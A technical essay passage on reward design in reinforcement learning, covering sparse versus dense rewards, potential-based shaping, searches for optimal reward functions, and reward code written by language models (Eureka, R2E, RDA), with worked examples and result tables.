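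For some tasks, a dense reward is the natural one. If a heating system should keep a room at 20 degrees, the reward can be minus the size of the difference between the temperature and 20. A success-only reward needs a tolerance, a time period, and a record of whether the temperature has left the permitted range. One of Abbeel and Ng's examples of a simple reward that explains complicated behaviour is also dense. Researchers have explained how primates move their limbs by assuming that the movements minimize jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This rule is short, but it applies at every instant of the movement.

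The count also depends on where the designer draws the line between the reward and the environment. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) discusses an "on-step" reward, which is the same for every move, like the maze robot's −1. This reward function does not mention the goal, so the 7 bits move into the rule that ends the run. The reward can then favor the wrong behavior if the run can end in other ways. For example, if falling into a pit also ends the run, jumping into a nearby one scores better than walking to a distant goal.

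### Sparse rewards that are long

A sparse reward can also have a very long description. The designer of a cleaning robot might want to give a reward of 1 if the room is clean at the end and 0 if it is not. That condition is short in English, but a program has to decide from camera images whether the room is clean. If the designer trains a neural network to make that decision, even a small one with a million parameters takes 16 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. To check something about the whole run, such as whether the robot broke anything, the program also needs a memory of earlier steps.

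*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes the same problem in robotics. People can explain a goal to each other in words or with a picture, but to compute a reward, robotics researchers have resorted to thermal cameras to track fluids and purpose-built vision systems to track objects. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward for driving may be "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but very hard to write as a function of the state of the road.

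"The room is clean" is a short description because the listener already knows what a clean room looks like. Similarly, the goal cell can be given by name because the agent already has a map and a way to find routes. A designer who has a trained judge can give it a brief instruction, but the description then also depends on the judge.

For some skills, people can't even describe the task in an English sentence. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what you are optimizing when you ride a bicycle. Many people can ride one, but I doubt many could answer. For such skills, a demonstration probably conveys the task more easily than any reward, sparse or dense.

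### What a short reward leaves out

A reward may also be short because the designer forgot something. Sorg imagines a designer whose first reward for a self-driving car penalizes crashes and rewards reaching the destination. The car drives on the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalize that, and it may also speed or change lanes constantly. The designer never wanted the car to do these things but took that for granted, and a reward that penalized them would have been longer.

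Abbeel and Ng list what they care about when driving on a highway: a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Each item needs a weight relative to the others, and although both can drive, they did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence. The resulting reward would be fairly long, and the two-line sparse reward is shorter only because it describes a different task. Abbeel and Ng's reward would also be dense, since speed and following distance change all the time.

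Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, use an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to argue that rewards are simple. A local friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport, so the goal is simpler than the route. The example is persuasive but incomplete, because the visitor also expects the friend to stay on the road and stop at red lights, and "get to the airport" includes neither.

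Michaud and colleagues accept that human objectives are too complicated to write out by hand. But they expect the complexity of those objectives to stay the same or increase slowly, while policies get much more complicated as agents become more capable. That seems plausible, though they do not measure either kind of complexity. The argument supports reward functions in general, including long ones learned by a machine, rather than sparse ones in particular.

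### Many rewards for one task

Even a designer who knows exactly what they want has many reward functions to choose from. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

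F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Over a run of T steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because all the potentials in between cancel. If the run goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit, the first term shrinks to nothing. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the agent's return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends on where it started and on nothing it did. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policies are still the best. The same reasoning works from any later state.

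Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle on a short track with a goal at the far end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 at each position also adds 3 on the way forward, but it subtracts 3 on the way back. Going forward and back then earns −2, the same as before the designer's change.

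In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to make other changes safely.

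This result is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem that only rescaling leaves the designer's preferences unchanged. Those preferences compare all histories, including ones that start or stop in different places. Shaping can change some of those comparisons without changing what the agent should do from any given state.

In the 100-cell grid, the designer can choose any potential for each of the 99 cells other than the goal, so infinitely many reward functions share the same best policies. The sparse one is among the shortest, but some dense ones are nearly as short. In one of the grids that Klassen describes, moves go as intended about 80 per cent of the time, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Describing this potential takes the goal's name, one extra number and a distance rule. At the other extreme, the designer can set each state's potential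 to the best expected return from that state, which requires solving the task first. The best action in every state then has the highest expected immediate reward, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead.

### Wins and captured queens

Sorg's chess-playing agent, which earns reward for taking the opponent's queen as well as for winning, can go wrong in the same way as the bicycle. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh suggest rewards of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. An agent that draws after capturing eight pawns, two bishops and a queen scores 1.7, while an agent that wins without capturing anything scores 1.

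The same piece values don't distort the score when they are used as a potential. Here the potential Φ is the total value of the pieces the opponent has lost, and rewards are not discounted. Each capture still earns its reward immediately, but the potential returns to zero when the game ends, which subtracts the 1.7. The draw is worth 0 again and the win is worth 1, so the total reward depends only on the result.

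### When adding a constant is harmless

Adding the same number c to every reward is a special case of shaping. As Müller and Kudenko point out, it is the same as giving every state the potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), since γΦ − Φ then equals c. If the agent runs forever, this does not change how policies rank, because every policy's return rises by the same amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, adding 2 to every reward raises every return by 200.

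If the agent's behaviour affects when the run ends, adding a constant c to every reward can change the best policy, because the final state must have a potential of zero. To keep the best policy the same, the designer would have to add c/(1 − γ) on the last step instead of c. This equals the discounted total of c over the last step and all the steps that would have followed, so the agent loses none of the added reward by finishing. The maze robot had only 2 added on its last step, as on every other step, so it did better to stay inside. Runs of a fixed length don't need this adjustment.

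Adding a constant to every reward can affect learning even when it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Q-learning often starts with an estimate of zero for every action. If the constant makes all the true returns positive, the first action the agent tries soon looks better than the untried ones, and the agent may stick with it. If the true returns are all negative, the untried actions look better and the agent explores more. Sorg therefore notes that reward functions that express the same preferences can lead to different behaviour, depending on the agent.

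### Why simplicity cannot pick out the right reward

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that when many reward functions fit a person's behaviour, choosing the simplest does not work as a way to find what the person wants. People make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the person's reward function and how the person turns it into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the result as showing that a preference for the simplest combination of the two always allows degenerate answers.

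Suppose someone drives to work by a slow route every day. They might want to arrive quickly but misjudge the traffic, want to take exactly this route and choose perfectly, have no goal and follow a fixed habit, or want to arrive late and be very good at it. All four explanations predict the same drive. The explanations based on wanting this exact route or following a habit need little more than a description of the route, so it is hard to find a shorter one. The first explanation is probably true, but it needs an account of how people misjudge traffic.

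This result is about inferring rewards from behaviour, and a designer who writes a reward by hand does not face the same ambiguity. But the result rules out defining a person's task as the shortest reward that explains what they do.

Machines can also learn a simple but wrong rule. Michaud and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small grid world, shown as an image of 11 by 11 pixels. The true reward was 1 when the agent moved onto a goal block and 0 otherwise. Computing it requires both the image before the move, which shows where the goal is, and the image after it. The network learned a shortcut that used only the second image, giving 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not. This was right throughout training because the agent covers the goal when it arrives.

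Michaud and colleagues edited the images to confirm that the network used the shortcut. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two, the network gave a reward close to 0. The shortcut is arguably the simpler of the two rules, and it fits the training data just as well.

### Transfer to new environments

Ng and Russell's other two adjectives, robust and transferable, can describe a sparse reward if it specifies what the designer wants. If someone builds a new wall across the 100-cell grid, the old policy table may send the agent into it, but a reward for reaching the goal cell is still correct. A reward that merely produces the right behaviour in one environment may fail in the next.

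Skalse and Abate find that a reward inferred from behaviour is not guaranteed to transfer to an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for arriving at A and −1 for arriving at B averages zero, so the agent's best behaviour is the same as if neither state gave a reward. In a new environment where the action always leads to A, the same reward function makes the action worth 1.

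The discount factor can cause trouble too. Suppose a designer shapes a reward with γ = 0.9, and someone later uses it to train an agent with γ = 0.99. The potentials no longer cancel, and each move leaves a remainder of

(0.9 − 0.99) × Φ(s′) = −0.09 × Φ(s′)

If states near the goal have a potential of 10, the agent now loses 0.9 at every step it spends there. The original sparse reward has no potentials, so it avoids this problem, but it can still have gaps that the first environment does not expose. For example, training a car only on streets without a shoulder would never show that its reward leaves the shoulder out.

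Michaud and colleagues used their flawed grid-world reward in a new environment with two goals. Its outputs there were badly wrong, since it gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Agents trained on it nevertheless did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal was still the best option. But Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment in which the learned reward would fail completely. If touching some object removed all the goals, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and get a true reward of zero.

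### Rewards that are both sparse and informative

A designer might look for a compromise if the sparsest reward gives the agent little help and the most helpful one is dense. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) treats this as an optimization problem. It measures sparseness by the number of states with a nonzero reward. Devidze and colleagues value sparseness because it makes a reward easier for people to read and check. They call a reward informative if good actions clearly beat bad ones within a short horizon, such as one, four or eight steps, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the end of the run to see the difference. Their method looks for the most informative reward that gives nonzero values to at most a chosen number of extra states. Any policy that is best under the new reward must also be best under the original.

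Devidze and colleagues tested this in a world of 49 cells divided into four rooms, where only one combination of state and action earned a reward, worth 10. They first rewarded progress by hand, giving the agent 1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one in five important cells, such as the doorways. This led the agent to a worse policy, possibly because it could earn 1 every second step by repeatedly stepping through a doorway and back. With the discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring moves that go astray, that is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. The problem disappeared when their method chose the reward values for the same five cells. The method also worked well when it chose the cells itself, even with only three.

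These rewards are sparse, but their descriptions are not especially short. Choosing five of the other 48 cells takes about 21 bits. Each chosen cell can have a different reward for each of the four actions, so there are up to 20 numbers to specify. Even at 5 bits per number, 20 numbers bring the total to 121 bits, while a policy table for the whole world takes 98. The policy could therefore be the shorter description in a task this small.

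Sparseness is also only one way to make a reward readable. A later thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), uses a task in which the agent has to pick up a key before it goes to the goal. The reward has to fit a small decision tree that checks, for example, whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the goal. Such a reward can be nonzero in many states and still be simple to describe.

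The method of Devidze and colleagues also starts from the original reward and the best policies for it, so somebody has to solve the task, at least approximately, before the method can produce a reward that makes the task easier to learn. The count of rewarded states does not include this work.

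## Simulation: searching for the reward that produces the most fitness

A designer who can't work out a helpful reward function in advance can look for one by trial and error. The designer trains agents on many different reward functions, measures the fitness each agent achieves, and keeps the reward function that led to the most fitness. Only the reward function changes between agents, and fitness is measured the same way for all of them.

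### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues call the winner of such a search the optimal reward function. As a formula,

r_opt = arg max (over r in R) of E[F(h)], with h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩ and M ∼ P

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and M is a random environment from a distribution P. ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for agent A living in M and learning from reward r, which produces a history h with fitness F(h). E[F(h)] is the average fitness over all the environments and over everything that chance decides within a lifetime, and "arg max" means the r that makes this average largest. Finding it takes an outer search with a learning agent inside it:

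1. The outer search picks a candidate reward function r.
2. A new agent starts life in a random environment and learns from r until its life ends.
3. The designer computes the fitness of the whole history. The agent never receives this number.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat in many environments, and the average fitness becomes the score of r.
5. The outer search moves on to the next candidate, and finally returns the one with the highest score.

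In the five-step example, the early reward totals 0.6 and the late reward is 1. With the fitness-based reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 takes the early reward. If the designer doubles the late reward to 2, its discounted value rises to 0.82, compared with 0.54 for the early reward, so the agent waits and its fitness rises from 0.6 to 1. The new reward function exaggerates how much the designer values the late event, but it is better for this agent. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would have waited even with the original reward.

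As long as the fitness-based reward is in R, the optimal reward can't do worse than it, because the optimal reward is the one in R with the highest average fitness. If no other reward beats the fitness-based one, the fitness-based one is itself optimal. This guarantee applies to true averages over P. A real search has to estimate them from a limited number of lifetimes, and the luckiest of several thousand candidates will look better than it is. The guarantee also doesn't cover environments outside P.

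### A small penalty for thirst

In Hungry-Thirsty, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and only eating adds to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each agent used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and lived for 75,000 steps. They also tried several learning and exploration rates for each reward function and kept the best result, so that no reward function scored poorly just because of unsuitable settings.

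The winner, in the usual order, was

[−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]

Many reward functions beat every fitness-based one throughout the agents' lives, and simple fitness-based rewards such as [0, 0, 1, 1] did very badly. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because Singh and colleagues report p-values below 0.00001 for their comparisons. At that level, 3,240 tests would produce only about 0.03 false positives on average.

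Under the best reward function, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step if it is thirsty and 0.01 if it is not, so the thirst penalty is 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. With some other reward functions, agents went thirsty far less often, but they focused so much on water that they ate too little.

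At 0.04 per step, a five-step walk to the water while thirsty reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. This is less than half of what it gets for a meal, so it still has good reason to leave the water and look for food. The penalty also means that drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. Under the fitness-based reward, drinking leads to reward only after the agent has crossed the grid and eaten, and a new agent needs many such trips to learn the connection.

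The last two numbers in the winning reward look odd because they give a well-fed agent more reward when it is thirsty than when it isn't. The agent can only be both well-fed and thirsty if thirst returns on the step after a meal, which happens one time in ten. The search therefore provided little evidence about the reward for that state, and I wouldn't conclude much from it.

Water is useful in every version of this world, so the search can build that into the reward. But each agent has to learn where the food and water are, because their locations change from one life to the next.

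*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) searched with genetic programming, which breeds small programs by varying the more successful ones, instead of trying every combination on a coarse grid of values. With hunger and thirst as inputs, it found a reward function that beat the winner of the exhaustive search, because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position as an input led to a slightly better reward function still. Adding up to four inputs of random numbers slowed the search relatively little.

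### Boxes: rewards for play

Singh and colleagues built a second world, Boxes, in which useful behaviour may take thousands of steps to increase fitness, whereas a drink in Hungry-Thirsty can do so within a few. Boxes has the same grid, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The reward can depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. They searched 54,000 reward functions.

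In one version, food is available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that time adds to fitness. The later paper by Singh and colleagues lists the best rewards for both:

| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food after step 10,000: best | Food after step 10,000: best fitness-based |
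|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

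When food comes late, the best reward function takes 0.05 from a hungry agent at each step, but only 0.01 if it has just opened a box. This difference gets the agent to practise finding and opening boxes while they are still empty. The agent then eats at close to its full rate as soon as food appears. An agent with the fitness-based reward begins to learn that boxes are worth opening only once food appears.

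The best reward also led agents to run back and forth between the two boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is longer than the average trip to the other box. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Here too, some rewards encouraged the behavior too strongly, so agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but had too little time to eat.

Singh and colleagues compare this to intrinsic motivation in animals. Psychologists had observed monkeys working on mechanical puzzles for hours without any external reward, for example. In their view, evolution made play and exploration rewarding in themselves because they tend to help an animal later in life. Their experiment shows that selection for fitness can produce such a reward, at least in a world where practice is useful later.

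The outer search needs far more experience than any single agent does. Testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments for 20,000 steps each takes 216 billion steps, and the different learning settings multiply that further. An agent that could learn for roughly that long in an unchanging world would do well with the fitness-based reward. The search makes sense if many short-lived agents will use the result, as in evolution, or if simulated experience is much easier to get than real experience. Singh and colleagues wanted to show what good rewards look like and did not try to make the search efficient.

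### Optimistic starting values

Some of the advantage of the winning rewards may simply come from more exploration. All these agents started with value estimates close to zero, so a small loss at every step makes untried actions look better and encourages exploration. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] can't have this effect because it contains no negative numbers.

The fairer comparison is with fitness-based rewards that can be negative on steps that add nothing to fitness. In Boxes, the best of these gave −0.005 and −0.01 on such steps. They did much better than the simple fitness-based rewards, but worse than the best rewards overall.

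Sorg controlled for this effect more systematically in a world called Fish-or-Bait. It is another six-by-six grid, with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1.0, but the agent can catch a fish only if it brings an uneaten worm. The agent's own reward takes one of three values, depending on whether it has just eaten a fish, a worm, or neither.

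As a control, Sorg added the same constant c to all three of the designer's numbers, which gives 1.0 + c, 0.04 + c and c. For lives of a fixed length, this leaves the designer's ranking of histories unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has the same effect as subtracting 100c from all the starting values. Sorg chose the best c between −1 and 1 for each length of life, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, and compared the result with the best of all the three-number rewards. The best three-number reward scored higher at every length, by a small margin up to 25,000 steps and by about 450 points beyond 40,000. Optimistic starting values therefore can't explain the whole gain.

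The best reward also changed abruptly with the length of life. In lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, agents with the best reward got nearly all their fitness from worms, and from 26,000 steps they got nearly all of it from fish. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, while an agent can quickly learn to stand beside the worms and gain 0.04 fitness per step. Over 26,000 steps, the worms provide about 1,040 fitness. To match that in the 14,000 steps left after learning to fish, an agent has to gain about 0.074 per step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps.

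For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave the agent a high reward for eating worms and a heavy penalty for eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The agent had time to learn to fish, but not enough time afterwards to make it worthwhile. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function penalized eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait on the way to fish. With the best shifted version of the designer's reward, agents switched to fishing only when lives reached about 40,000 steps. The best reward function depends on the agent as well as the task. Sorg found that the switch came later when the agent took more random actions, because it ate its bait by accident more often.

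### Why the gain comes from the agent's limits

An agent with unlimited time and the right learning method would learn to fish from the designer's own reward. Sorg makes the more general point that if an agent always finds the policy with the highest expected fitness when it receives the fitness-based reward, no other reward can improve on that. If another reward does lead to more fitness, something must have kept the agent from making full use of the fitness-based one. This could be a short life, a poor memory, or a discount factor that doesn't match the designer's measure, as in the five-step example.

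The economists Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar argument about human preferences in 2006. Many people fear all snakes, even those they know are harmless. Because people sometimes misidentify snakes, and a mistake can be fatal, a general fear may serve them better than judging each snake for themselves.

Sorg tested the argument by varying how far an agent could plan ahead. The agent, a bird, looks for worms in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. Only one worm is present at a time, and after the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm, and planning eight steps ahead is always enough to find a route to it. A bird that plans only three steps ahead often finds no reward within reach. It then has no reason to prefer any direction and moves at random.

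The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took on the previous step earns no bonus, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. This encourages the bird to keep searching new places. Sorg tested planning depths from zero to nine, with 200 runs of 200,000 steps at each depth:

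- At depth zero the bird doesn't plan at all, so its reward makes no difference.
- At intermediate depths the best reward helped a great deal. At some depths it was worth at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.
- From depth eight the fitness-based reward already produced the best behaviour, and no other reward improved on it.

This is the pattern one would expect if the reward compensates for short-sightedness.

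In a harder version, the bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. It can plan as far ahead as it likes, but its model of the world assumes that what it currently observes is all that matters. The model therefore predicts food wherever the bird has found it before, even if the bird has just checked and found nothing. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms that a bird ate in 10,000 steps:

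| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Best | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the bird did far worse than one moving at random, because it kept going back to the same place. The best reward weighted the recency bonus at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147.

However, the bonus also gives the bird information that the fitness-based reward does not. Calculating the bonus requires a record of when the bird last took each action, which the bird's own state doesn't include. Sorg also tested an agent that kept proper track of where the worm might be. It ate 0.115 worms per step, while the agent with the best reward ate 0.075, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.

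Rewards that compensate for a limitation of the agent may also be easier to reuse. Another of Sorg's worlds has a dark room in the middle where the agent can't tell two squares apart. With the fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side and ate 0.014 worms per step. Sorg then added a penalty for going where the agent's predictions had often been wrong, plus a small bonus for trying new things. The agent learned to walk around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, about the most possible without crossing it. With rounded weights, the same reward also worked in a world where a fan blew the agent off course, raising the rate from 0.034 to 0.080. The two worlds are small and similar, so this is only modest evidence that such rewards transfer.

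### When the best shaping reward falls short

Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in how promising the agent's state is, also helps an agent without changing which policies are best. If the designer knows the environment well enough, this shaping may be all the agent needs. But in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes the important corners change from life to life, so giving each square a fixed potential can't lead every agent to the right place.

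Singh and colleagues give two further reasons why shaping may not be enough. The first is that its effect wears off. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for agents such as Q-learners, shaping is equivalent to choosing different starting values. Further learning gradually overwrites those values. In the version of Boxes with late food, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have to keep working for 10,000 steps in which opening them leads to nothing.

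The second reason concerns agents that can never reach the best policy. The bird with the faulty model gets stuck because going back to the same place is the best plan under its model. Shaping doesn't change which plan is best, so it can't fix this, while the recency bonus works because it makes a different plan best.

Sorg found a further limitation in agents that plan ahead. If such an agent looks d steps ahead, shaping changes the value of each possible plan by

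γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the present state and s_d is the last state in the plan. Since all the plans start in the same state, only the last state can affect the choice between them. If looking ahead only d steps is the agent's only limitation, this is enough. The designer can set Φ(s_d) to the best return available from that state onwards, which exactly replaces the part of the future that the agent leaves out.

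Many practical planners are also limited to a random sample of what might happen, so their estimates contain errors at every step of the plan. These errors don't cancel out, because the planner picks whichever option looks best. For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. The planner therefore overrates the situation, and the error grows as it repeats this at each step. A general reward can correct for this along the way, but shaping can't, because it gives the same total to any two routes of equal length between the same two states.

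Sorg compared general rewards with shaping rewards in small mazes with pits, where a slip sends the agent back to the start. The planner sampled only two outcomes for each action. General rewards beat shaping rewards at every planning depth tested and led to nearly optimal behaviour. Planning further ahead worsened the performance of an agent with the ideal potential, because it added more sampling errors before the potential took effect.

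The results in the board game Othello were less clear-cut. The general and shaping rewards used the same 64 numbers, one for each square of the board, and the planner sampled 100 continuations before each move. The general reward did better when the planner looked 16 moves ahead. It had no advantage at two moves, where there was little sampling error to correct. At 32 moves, it did no better than the best shaping reward Sorg found, possibly because the errors had become too large for either reward to correct. Shaping can therefore fall short, but by how much depends on the planner.

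### Improving the reward during one lifetime

Testing every candidate works for three or four numbers but not for hundreds. Sorg therefore developed PGRD, short for "policy gradient for reward design", which improves the reward while the agent is using it. A planning agent turns its reward function into a score for each action, and usually picks an action with a high score. If the designer slightly changes one number in the reward function, the scores change slightly, and so do the probabilities of the actions. PGRD calculates these effects and uses them as follows:

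1. The agent plans with its present reward function and takes an action.
2. PGRD works out how a small change in each number of the reward function would have affected the probability of that action.
3. It adds the result to a running record, z, in which older actions gradually count for less.
4. When the designer's reward r arrives, PGRD updates the numbers β in the agent's reward function by the rule β ← β + α × r × z, where α is a small step size.

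If an action leads to a high designer's reward, this rule changes the agent's reward function to make that action more likely. The designer's reward thus influences the agent's behaviour through the reward function. Sorg proved that the process converges under certain conditions, though typically to a reward function that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall.

Sorg tested PGRD on a version of the worm world in which looking seven steps ahead is enough. The reward function had 324 adjustable numbers. At every depth below seven, agents with an adjustable reward did better than agents that kept the designer's reward. At depth seven, adjusting the reward could not improve performance. Sorg then gave the agents a map that left out the walls between the corridors. They still eventually reached the best possible performance, but took more than ten times as long, and the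 agent that ignored the map learned fastest.

PGRD avoids testing thousands of agents, but sparse rewards are still a problem. Its updates to the agent's reward function are proportional to the designer's reward, r. If r is zero until the task succeeds, and the agent never succeeds by chance, the agent's reward function never changes.

### Rewards written by language models

In the methods so far, somebody had to decide in advance what the reward could depend on, such as thirst or the time since an action. A language model can suggest these features. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions as computer code. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), Eureka trains an agent on each of several candidate functions and selects the best. The language model then reads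 statistics on how each part of that function behaved during training and writes improved versions. Like the earlier methods, Eureka runs an outer search around a learning agent, but its search can draw on what the language model has learned about walking, grasping or opening doors.

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues counted fitness over the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes, whereas searches like Eureka usually score only the behaviour the agent has learned by the end of training.

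*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure of task performance only to choose between reward functions, never to train the agent. A language model has three separate roles in the method, which are to propose unusual rewards, make careful repairs to the best reward so far, and combine parts of two good ones. The method keeps the five best rewards from all earlier rounds, so a bad round doesn't lose them. It trains 80 agents per task, in five rounds of 16 candidates.

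Chang and colleagues compared the results with a sparse reward for completing the task, the dense rewards that experts had written for each benchmark, and Eureka. Higher numbers are better for all six simulated robots, but each task has its own scale:

| Task | Sparse | Written by experts | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
| Anymal | −1.96 | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.014 |
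| Quadcopter | −0.345 | −0.091 | −0.042 | −0.021 |
| AllegroHand | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |

The sparse reward came last on every task, usually by a wide margin. On a scale where the sparse reward scores 0 and the experts' reward scores 1, Chang and colleagues report averages of 1.46 for Eureka and 2.49 for R2E. Much of the gain over the experts' reward comes from FrankaCabinet, a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet and the experts' reward worked poorly. Without that task, the averages fall to 1.13 and 1.36, which are still above the experts' score.

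The search also gives R2E an advantage over the experts' rewards, which the comparison uses unchanged. After one round of 16 candidates, R2E scored 4.83 on Ant, below the experts' 6.33, although it was already ahead on AllegroHand with 16.58. Its scores were still rising after seven rounds. A search this long may also fit the reward to one learning algorithm, so it could be less useful with another.

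A sparse measure can work well for choosing between rewards even if agents can't learn from it. An agent in training needs feedback on whether it is getting closer to success, but the outer search only has to compare finished agents, which it can do if some of them have succeeded. If none have, the search lacks feedback too. On one of R2E's tasks, in which two robot hands lift an object, every reward in the first round led to a score of zero. The scores alone gave no basis for choosing between the rewards, but the language model could still read the failed reward functions and try something different, and later rounds succeeded.

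Lee and colleagues focus more on what the outer search should measure. Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), first splits a written instruction into subtasks. After training an agent on each candidate reward, it shows videos of the agent's behaviour to a model that can interpret images. This model scores each subtask, explains what went wrong, and revises the reward code. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score from the videos, not the one with the highest success rate.

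On 12 tabletop tasks, a robot arm trained with a success-only reward succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. The success rate was 74 per cent with the benchmark's dense, human-written rewards, 87 per cent with Eureka and 90 per cent with RDA. Lee and colleagues also had a second model rate how well the behaviour followed the instruction, from 0 to 1. RDA scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87. The difference was larger on four simulated humanoid tasks, where RDA scored 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and the human-written rewards 0.25. The success rate on these tasks was 42 per cent with RDA, slightly lower than with Eureka, and 8 per cent with the human-written rewards.

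One of the humanoid tasks was to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. RDA's early rewards soon led to success on every attempt, so the success rate could no longer show any improvement. But the humanoid leaned its body against the package instead of using its hands, and its behaviour scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. RDA then changed the reward so that moving the package forward earned nothing unless both hands were touching it. After further revisions, the score rose to 0.68.

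The ratings may be unreliable because one OpenAI model guided the search and another judged the result. If both models make the same mistakes, a reward could score well with both for behaviour that a person would reject.

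## Evolutionary experiments: total reward as a fitness score

The searches in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes used fitness to choose a reward function, and each agent then learned from that reward during its life. A designer can also skip the learning and select policies directly by fitness. Each candidate policy runs from start to finish, and the designer adds up its rewards, regardless of when they arrived. The total both measures the candidate's performance and determines how much it influences the next generation.

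### One number per run

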